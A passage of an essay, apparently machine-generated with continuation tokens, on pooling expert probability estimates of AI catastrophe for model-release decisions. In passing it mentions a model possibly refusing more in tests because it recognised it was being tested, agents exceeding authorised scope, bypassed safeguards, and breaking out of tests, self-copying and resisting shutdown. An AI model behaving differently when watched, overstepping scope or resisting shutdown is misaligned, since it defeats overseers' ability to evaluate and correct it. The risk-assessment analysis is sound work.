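For a release decision, the factors might be what the model can do, how well the safeguards held under attack, how quickly the company would notice misuse, and whether it could reverse the release. Without a procedure for assessing these factors, an impressive result on the first day can bias how reviewers judge later evidence. For example, a reviewer who already likes the model may read an ambiguous test result as a pass.

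The best evidence for the procedure comes from hiring. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) reviewed decades of research and estimated the correlation with later job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. There is no comparable body of evidence for one-off company decisions. The procedure also can't account for a factor nobody listed, although leaving the overall judgement until last gives someone a chance to mention it.

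### How far these results apply to AI

Gary Klein, who had studied firefighters, long disagreed with Kahneman about intuition. Their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), concluded that intuition can be trusted when the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had long practice with clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players meet both conditions, but neither condition holds for AI catastrophe, so confidence or seniority is no reason to trust someone's intuition about it.

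The lack of known AI catastrophes also weakens the case for formulas, because there are no outcomes to fit them to. The best formula in Dawes's table reached 0.46 because someone had fitted it to known diagnoses. The inputs to the cyberattack models came largely from experts or from a language model imitating them. Choosing such a model over an expert's overall estimate therefore means choosing many small judgements over one large one, and the 136 studies don't compare those.

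The formulas in the two middle rows of the table are easier to apply to AI, because neither requires data on outcomes. A company could ask its reviewers to rate a few dozen hypothetical models, work out how much weight the reviewers give to each kind of evidence, and apply those weights consistently to real models. Or it could weight every factor equally. Both methods require someone to know whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, which is sometimes unclear with AI. For example, a model that refuses a larger share of dangerous requests in tests may be safer, or it may have recognised that it was being tested.

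*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best language-model forecasting programs on Metaculus. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead had been 20 points. These programs could give a developer a cheap second opinion on near-term questions, and unlike a person, they can attempt an old question again without remembering the answer.

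People deciding whether to release an AI system need conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen under each option. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that AI programs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. It adds that nobody yet has a good measure of how they do now.

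Many smaller events involving AI recur and give forecasters feedback, such as outsiders bypassing a new model's safeguards, agents exceeding their authorised scope, and companies banning accounts for misuse. The hiring and sales studies are a fair guide for these events, so a developer has good reason to start from a formula and adjust its result only for checkable facts. For events closer to catastrophe, nobody has shown that formulas are more accurate than expert judgement, so the reasons to use them are that they are consistent and open to criticism.

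### Records that would settle the matter

Developers could test whether their own judgement makes a risk model's forecasts more accurate, at least for smaller events. Before each release, a company would record the risk model's forecast for events that could happen within a year, the adjusted forecast, who adjusted it and why. The forecasts might cover whether anyone will get round the main safeguards within 30 days, or in how many of every million tasks an agent will act outside its instructions. A year later, the company would score both sets of forecasts against what happened.

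A company could manage to collect enough forecasts to test whether adjustments help. If adjustments improved 60% of forecasts, it would need about 200 scored forecasts for an 80% chance of distinguishing that from coin-flipping. Ten questions on each of 20 releases would provide 200, but forecasts about the same release tend to be right or wrong together, so the company would need more. Companies that pooled their records would have enough sooner.

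The log should separate large adjustments from small ones and upward adjustments from downward ones, because the sales study found very different results for each. It should also include adjustments that the company rejected and tests that ended without an incident. Otherwise the company would remember when its experts spotted a real exception to the estimate and forget when they imagined one.

The next evidence on longer-range judgement will come in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions are due to be resolved. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. Researchers will then be able to use forecasts made five to eight years ahead to check again whether more accurate forecasters tend to hold any particular view of extinction risk.

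The sceptics and the concerned participants also predicted how much resolving each crux would change their own estimates. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the kind of real-world demonstration that the sceptics had asked for, although breaking out of a test is different from self-copying and resisting shutdown. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would show whether they update as they said they would.

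## How to combine experts who disagree

Even if those 22 forecasters gave new estimates, they would probably still disagree, and a developer who needs a single value for *p* would have to pool their answers, which means using a rule to combine them into one probability. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% and another at 20%, the pooled figure could be about 4%, 17% or 46%, depending on what each expert knows and what they believed before learning it.

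### Two kinds of average

If one expert estimates 15% and another 20%, the simple average is 17.5%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which statisticians also call logarithmic pooling. The first expert's odds are 15 to 85, or 0.176, and the second's are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The square root of their product gives odds of 0.21, or a probability of 17.4%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) interprets this result as the estimate of an imaginary expert whose evidence is as strong as the experts' evidence on average.

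The choice between the two averages hardly matters when the experts are this close together, but it matters a lot for 0.1% and 25%, the starting medians of the sceptics and the concerned forecasters. The simple average of those medians is about 12.6%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.8%. In the release example, 12.6% favours staged release and 1.8% favours full release.

The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to low estimates. If the sceptic said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the simple average would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall tenfold, to 0.18%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of 0.1% and 50%, which combine to about 3%, although their simple average is 25%. If any expert says zero, the result is zero. This sensitivity is a serious drawback when estimating the risk of a catastrophe, because few people can tell a risk of one in 1,000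 from one in 100,000.

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* also cites studies in which logarithmic pooling did very well on real forecasts. Researchers could check the outcomes of those forecasts, so the studies are weak evidence of how well the method works for estimates of extinction.

A developer who thinks one of the two experts is right, but has no idea which, should use the simple average, for the same reason that it was the correct summary of Froolow's simulations. The geometric mean makes more sense if she thinks both experts have interpreted the same evidence reasonably and wants a figure between their estimates.

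### Independent evidence and the prior

An average always lies between the two estimates. If the experts know different things, the right answer may lie outside that range. Suppose both began with the same prior, and each then saw evidence that the other has not seen. Under Bayes' rule, the developer should count both pieces of evidence in full, which gives

combined odds = first expert's odds × second expert's odds / prior odds

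With a 50% prior (odds of 1), the combined odds are 0.176 × 0.25 = 0.044, a probability of 4.2%. With a 5% prior (odds of 1/19), the combined odds are 0.84, a probability of about 46%.

| Shared prior | Combined probability | Best option in the release example |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | Delay |
| 5% | 46% | Staged release |
| 10% | 28% | Staged release |
| 50% | 4.2% | Staged release |

If two experts both started at 50% and now put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20%, each has found evidence against it, and the combined probability should be lower than either estimate. If they both started at 5%, each has found evidence of danger, and the combined probability should be higher than either estimate. Changing the prior from 50% to 5% moves the answer by more than 40 percentage points, whereas changing the averaging formula moved it by 0.1.

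Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) call it synergy when the combined probability is higher than any individual estimate. They argue that this is an advantage of multiplying over averaging, which can't produce synergy. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) adds that laypeople can sometimes use a similar rule to resolve disagreements between experts whose evidence they haven't heard.

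But multiplying gives badly wrong answers when the evidence overlaps. Five experts who each moved from 5% to 15% would combine to 96% if their evidence were independent. If all five had moved because they read the same report, the combined estimate should still be 15%. Applied to a survey of hundreds of researchers, the formula would turn modest individual estimates into near certainty.

In most real cases, the experts' evidence partly overlaps. Suppose the original two experts both started at 5% and both read an incident report with a likelihood ratio of 3, and the rest of each expert's evidence is private. Counting the report once gives a combined probability of 22%, compared with 46% if the developer counts it twice. AI experts read many of the same papers and know about the same incidents, so the right answer for them is probably closer to an average than to the full product, though nobody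 has measured how much their evidence overlaps.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, recommend the geometric method when experts have the same information and multiplication when their information is private. They think the simple average is justified mainly by its fairness, since it can give every committee member an equal say. They also conclude that no single rule suits every case.

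Averaging dilutes evidence that only one expert has. Suppose the expert at 15% sees a new report with a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises her estimate to 47%. Combining this with her colleague's 20% by taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 32%. If she had shown him the report first, he would have updated too, and the combined estimate would be 51%. A developer should ask experts what their estimates are based on and have them share evidence before averaging their estimates.

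Forecasting researchers sometimes try to correct for this dilution by pushing the average further from 50%. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* explains that a simple average of forecasts is underconfident, which gives this correction some support. But the result also depends on the starting point. Multiplying the pooled log odds by 1.5 lowers the estimate from 17.4% to 8.8%, whereas multiplying the change in log odds from a 5% prior by 1.5 raises it from 17.4% to 30%. A method that works on everyday questions with a base rate near 50% could therefore move an estimate of a rare catastrophe in the wrong direction.

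### Updating and subdividing the question

Suppose both experts read the same new report, again with a likelihood ratio of 5. The developer could update each expert's estimate and then pool the results, or pool the original estimates and then update the pooled estimate. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if both orders give the same final estimate.

Logarithmic pooling gives the same result whether the developer updates before or after pooling. For the experts at 0.1% and 25%, that result is 8.4%. The simple average gives 31.5% if she updates first and 41.8% if she pools first, so someone who controlled when the report came out could influence the result.

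The developer can remove this gap by also updating how much she trusts each expert. If the report had a 50% chance of appearing when a catastrophe was coming and a 10% chance otherwise, the concerned expert would have given it a 20% chance of appearing and the sceptic about 10%. The concerned expert thought the report twice as likely, so its appearance is evidence that he is right. Doubling his weight relative to the sceptic's raises the first answer to about 41.8% too.

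Lohn gives external Bayesianity as a reason to prefer logarithmic pooling, but the footnote in his brief that explains the term describes a different property, getting the same answer whichever experts an analyst combines first. In the footnote's example, which combines three experts in pairs, a simple average also gives the same answer in both orders.

Logarithmic pooling has a weakness of its own, because its answer can depend on how finely the developer divides the question. Suppose the experts split their estimates between two kinds of catastrophe:

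| | Misuse | Loss of control | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| Second expert | 2% | 18% | 80% |

Pooling all three outcomes by the geometric method gives a 14.5% chance of catastrophe, whereas pooling the totals of 15% and 20% gave 17.4%. The simple average gives 17.5% either way. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis using Bayesian Inference* (2022) reports that no formula avoids both problems. Copying one expert's answer does avoid them, but that isn't really pooling. A developer should therefore decide how to divide the question into outcomes before she sees the estimates.

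### Recording belief, plausibility and ignorance

Every method so far starts from one probability per expert, which doesn't show how much that expert knows. In May 2026 Lohn proposed recording the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it, and the remaining ignorance as separate numbers that add up to 1.

His die has one star, two blank faces and three unseen ones, so the evidence for a star is 1/6, the evidence against is 2/6, and ignorance is 3/6. "Belief" is the evidence for a claim, here 1/6. "Plausibility" is whatever the evidence doesn't rule out, here 4/6. If someone revealed the three unseen faces, belief and plausibility would both equal the ordinary probability.

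An expert who says 25% might mean that strong evidence points to a one in four chance of catastrophe. She might also mean that she knows almost nothing, and that the little she knows is three to one against catastrophe. Lohn shows that sceptics at 0.1% and concerned experts at 25% could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only in how much evidence they see against it. He doesn't claim that they do, and the reasons the forecasters gave in their discussions suggest that they also differ in their belief in catastrophe.

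Lohn then combines the estimates of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. The result depends on what the other 85% and 80% represent. If they represent ignorance, neither expert has evidence against catastrophe, so the plausibility is 1. The combined belief is the chance that at least one expert's evidence holds up, which is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32.

If the remainder is all evidence against catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other:

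- Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both oppose it: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the remaining 0.71 to add up to 1. Belief and plausibility are then both 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 0.03 and plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

Lohn also tries an intermediate case, in which an analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and treats the other 70% as ignorance.

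| Treatment of each expert's remaining weight | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| All evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| All evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Mostly ignorance (30% reliability) | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Mostly ignorance (30% reliability) | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The 0.042 is the same figure that Bayes' rule gave from a 50% prior. When experts assign no probability to ignorance, Dempster's rule treats a 15% estimate as evidence against catastrophe. That is wrong for an expert who started at 5%, because the evidence raised their estimate. So the method doesn't remove the need for a prior.

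Dempster's rule assumes that sources are independent. If two experts read the same report and each takes 15% belief and 85% ignorance from it, Dempster's rule and Yager's rule both raise their combined belief to 28%, even though the second expert has added nothing. Cattaneo's *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* proposes a different rule for sources that may overlap. For experts who share evidence, Lohn suggests applying logarithmic pooling to the three numbers, which in the 30% reliability case gives a belief of 5.2% and leaves ignorance at 70%.

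Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules and answers is an important shortcoming, and that some combinations are paradoxical. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that the patient has concussion, and each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. Dempster's rule gives the tumour a belief of 1, meaning certainty, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible. Yager's rule gives the tumour a belief of 0.0001 and counts the rest as ignorance, which is much more sensible.

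Lohn also warns that belief and plausibility, like probability, are "attempts to quantify the unknowable". They may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. He thinks their main value is in describing risk clearly. He recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

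### Pearl's criticism

Lohn quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of these methods, as agreeing that they "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". In the next sentence of the source, *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl 1990), Pearl adds that the available ways of combining evidence cannot use this richness to support sensible decisions, and that simpler methods based on likelihoods challenge them.

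Pearl interprets belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which can be very different from the probability that the claim is true. In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will guess which by tossing a coin, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul has a 50% chance of winning, but his belief that he will win is 0, because neither side of the coin guarantees it. If he learns the filling, his belief rises to 0.5, whether it is ham or turkey. Someone who made decisions by belief might therefore pay to learn the filling, although the answer couldn't change their chance of winning.

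Pearl also shows that the gap between belief and plausibility doesn't reliably measure ignorance. Suppose one of three prisoners, each equally likely, has been condemned. The first prisoner asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will live, and the jailer names the second. If the first prisoner is the condemned one, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he chooses. The first prisoner's chance of dying could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives 1/2 for both belief and plausibility, so the gap is zero despite this ignorance.

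These are strong objections to choosing a release by belief alone. Pearl writes in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* that even researchers who use the approach acknowledged problems with using it to guide decisions. Lohn can accept much of this criticism, since he wants experts to report belief and plausibility alongside probability.

Pearl suggests converting belief into a likelihood ratio. If evidence supports a claim to degree *b* and the remainder is assigned to ignorance, the ratio is 1/(1 − *b*). The combined belief of 0.32 becomes a ratio of 1.47, which would raise a 5% prior only to about 7%. The developer could use that 7% in the release example, where staged release would be best. Without the conversion, she might mistake a belief of 0.32 for a 32% chance of catastrophe.

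Pearl's view had softened by 1999, when he wrote in *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1999) that thinking of belief as a "probability of necessity" had helped him see where the method would be useful. It might suit a regulator who has to prove that a model is dangerous before acting, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how likely it is to be dangerous, whether or not anyone can prove it.

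### Weighting experts by their performance

A developer could also give more weight to experts who have done better on questions with known answers. The risk analyst Roger Cooke described the best-known version of this method in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). The analyst asks experts test questions from their own field, choosing ones that the analyst knows the answers to but the experts don't. For each question, the experts give a middle estimate and a range that they think is 90% likely to contain the answer.

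Cooke's method scores experts on calibration and on how narrow their ranges are. About nine in ten of a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the true answer. If five out of ten miss, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would miss five or more only about once in 600 tests. Experts with narrower ranges get more weight, but only if their calibration is good enough. The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' answers to the questions that matter, and some experts may get no weight.

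The evidence for performance weights is fairly encouraging. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, calculated weights from some of the test questions and checked them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. An earlier check by Robert Clemen (2008) found an advantage in only 9 of 14 studies, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Both checks used test questions, so neither shows directly that the weights help with questions no one can answer yet.

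Weighting the experts at 15% and 20% differently can't change much, because any weighted average lies between their estimates. Weighting could matter more for the experts at 0.1% and 25%. If the developer takes a simple weighted average, staged release is best whenever the concerned expert gets more than about 12% of the weight. The developer would therefore need very strong evidence in the sceptic's favour to release to everyone.

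The 2022 tournament gives her no such evidence, because participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on extinction. Cooke's method is more useful for the inputs to a risk model, such as how many attacks a criminal group makes each year or how long a company takes to notice a break-in. Analysts can write test questions about similar quantities, and they can check some of the forecasts within a year or two.

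### Structured discussion

Experts who only send in numbers can't correct each other's mistakes or share what they know. If they meet instead, a senior or talkative person may dominate. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of discussion without this problem. Experts answer separately and anonymously, a moderator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers. They repeat this until the answers stop changing much.

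*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews the evidence on Delphi groups. They were more accurate than averages of separate individuals' answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Many of these studies tested students on general-knowledge questions, so the results may not apply to specialists forecasting new technology.

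Discussion also affects which pooling rule is appropriate. Suppose the experts at 15% and 20% both started from 5% and have independent evidence. If they fully explain their evidence and accept each other's, both should move to about 46%. If they settle on 17.5% instead, it is likely that they either had the same evidence or compromised without exchanging it. A moderator can check by asking each expert which new fact changed her estimate.

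After a good discussion, the experts have much the same information, so the developer can average their answers. But she shouldn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation. If she keeps their estimates from before the discussion, she can see how far they agreed before they influenced each other.

Discussion may also do little to reduce a disagreement, as happened with the sceptics and the concerned forecasters. Another round of discussion is unlikely to help such a group unless something new has happened.

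### Reporting confidence separately

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports confidence and likelihood on separate scales. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. Likelihood terms express probabilities, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. The IPCC usually gives a likelihood only when its confidence is high.

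The IPCC's 2021 report shows why it is useful to separate a likely range from less certain possibilities. If greenhouse gas emissions are very high, it projects a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It adds, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres cannot be ruled out, because scientists understand too little about how ice sheets might collapse. A city planning a cheap sea wall might design for 1 metre, but a city planning a nuclear plant on the coast would want to know about the 2 metres. A single average would hide the possibility of that larger rise.

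An AI developer could ask for estimates in the same form:

- About 17%, low confidence: limited evidence, estimates of 15% and 20%.
- About 13%, low confidence: limited evidence, estimates of 0.1% and 25%.

If the developer uses the simple average, staged release is the best choice in both cases. But in the second case she would choose full release if she knew the sceptic was right, and staged release if she knew the concerned expert was. If she considers each equally likely to be right, learning which one is right would be worth about 1.5 units. In the first case it would be worth nothing, because she would choose staged release at both 15% and 20%. Someone who received only the pooled numbers could not see this difference.

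Probabilities expressed only in words can mislead readers. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the IPCC's likelihood terms on people in 24 countries and found that readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical ranges beside the words reduced this misreading. A developer should therefore ask experts for numerical probabilities and use words mainly to describe confidence.

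A further weakness of the IPCC's scale for AI is that it counts agreement between experts as a reason for confidence, even though agreement means much less when everyone has relied on the same sources. An assessor could add a line on where the estimates came from, such as "both experts relied mainly on the developer's own tests". The scale also gives no guidance on what to do when confidence is low. One option is to keep the whole range of the experts' probabilities and choose a policy that does acceptably across it. *Opinion Pooling* covers keeping the range, as well as averaging and multiplying the probabilities.

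### Which rule fits which situation

| Situation | Rule | Result for 15% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The experts interpret the same evidence differently | Geometric mean of odds | 17.4% |
| One expert is right, but nobody knows which | Simple average | 17.5% |
| The experts have independent evidence and a known shared prior | Multiply their odds and divide by the prior odds | 4.2% from a 50% prior, 46% from a 5% prior |
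| Their evidence partly overlaps | Count the shared evidence once, or have them exchange evidence and then average | 22% in the example of the shared report |
| They have track records on similar questions | Average weighted by performance | Between 15% and 20% |
| They know very little, or disagree about how much they know | Report the probabilities with confidence, or with belief and plausibility | "About 17%, low confidence" |

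The first two rows usually suit questions about AI catastrophe better than the third, because the experts share much of their evidence. Performance weights and multiplication suit narrower questions better, such as whether attackers will get past a particular safeguard, where testing teams may have run separate experiments and will soon find out who was right.

As with the choice of model, a developer may not need to choose a rule for combining the estimates. If the experts estimate 15% and 20%, staged release is best under either average. It is also best if the experts' evidence is independent, as long as their shared prior was between about 5% and 57%. If they estimate 0.1% and 25%, the best release depends on which average she uses, so she has to decide whether one expert is right or the truth lies somewhere between the two estimates.
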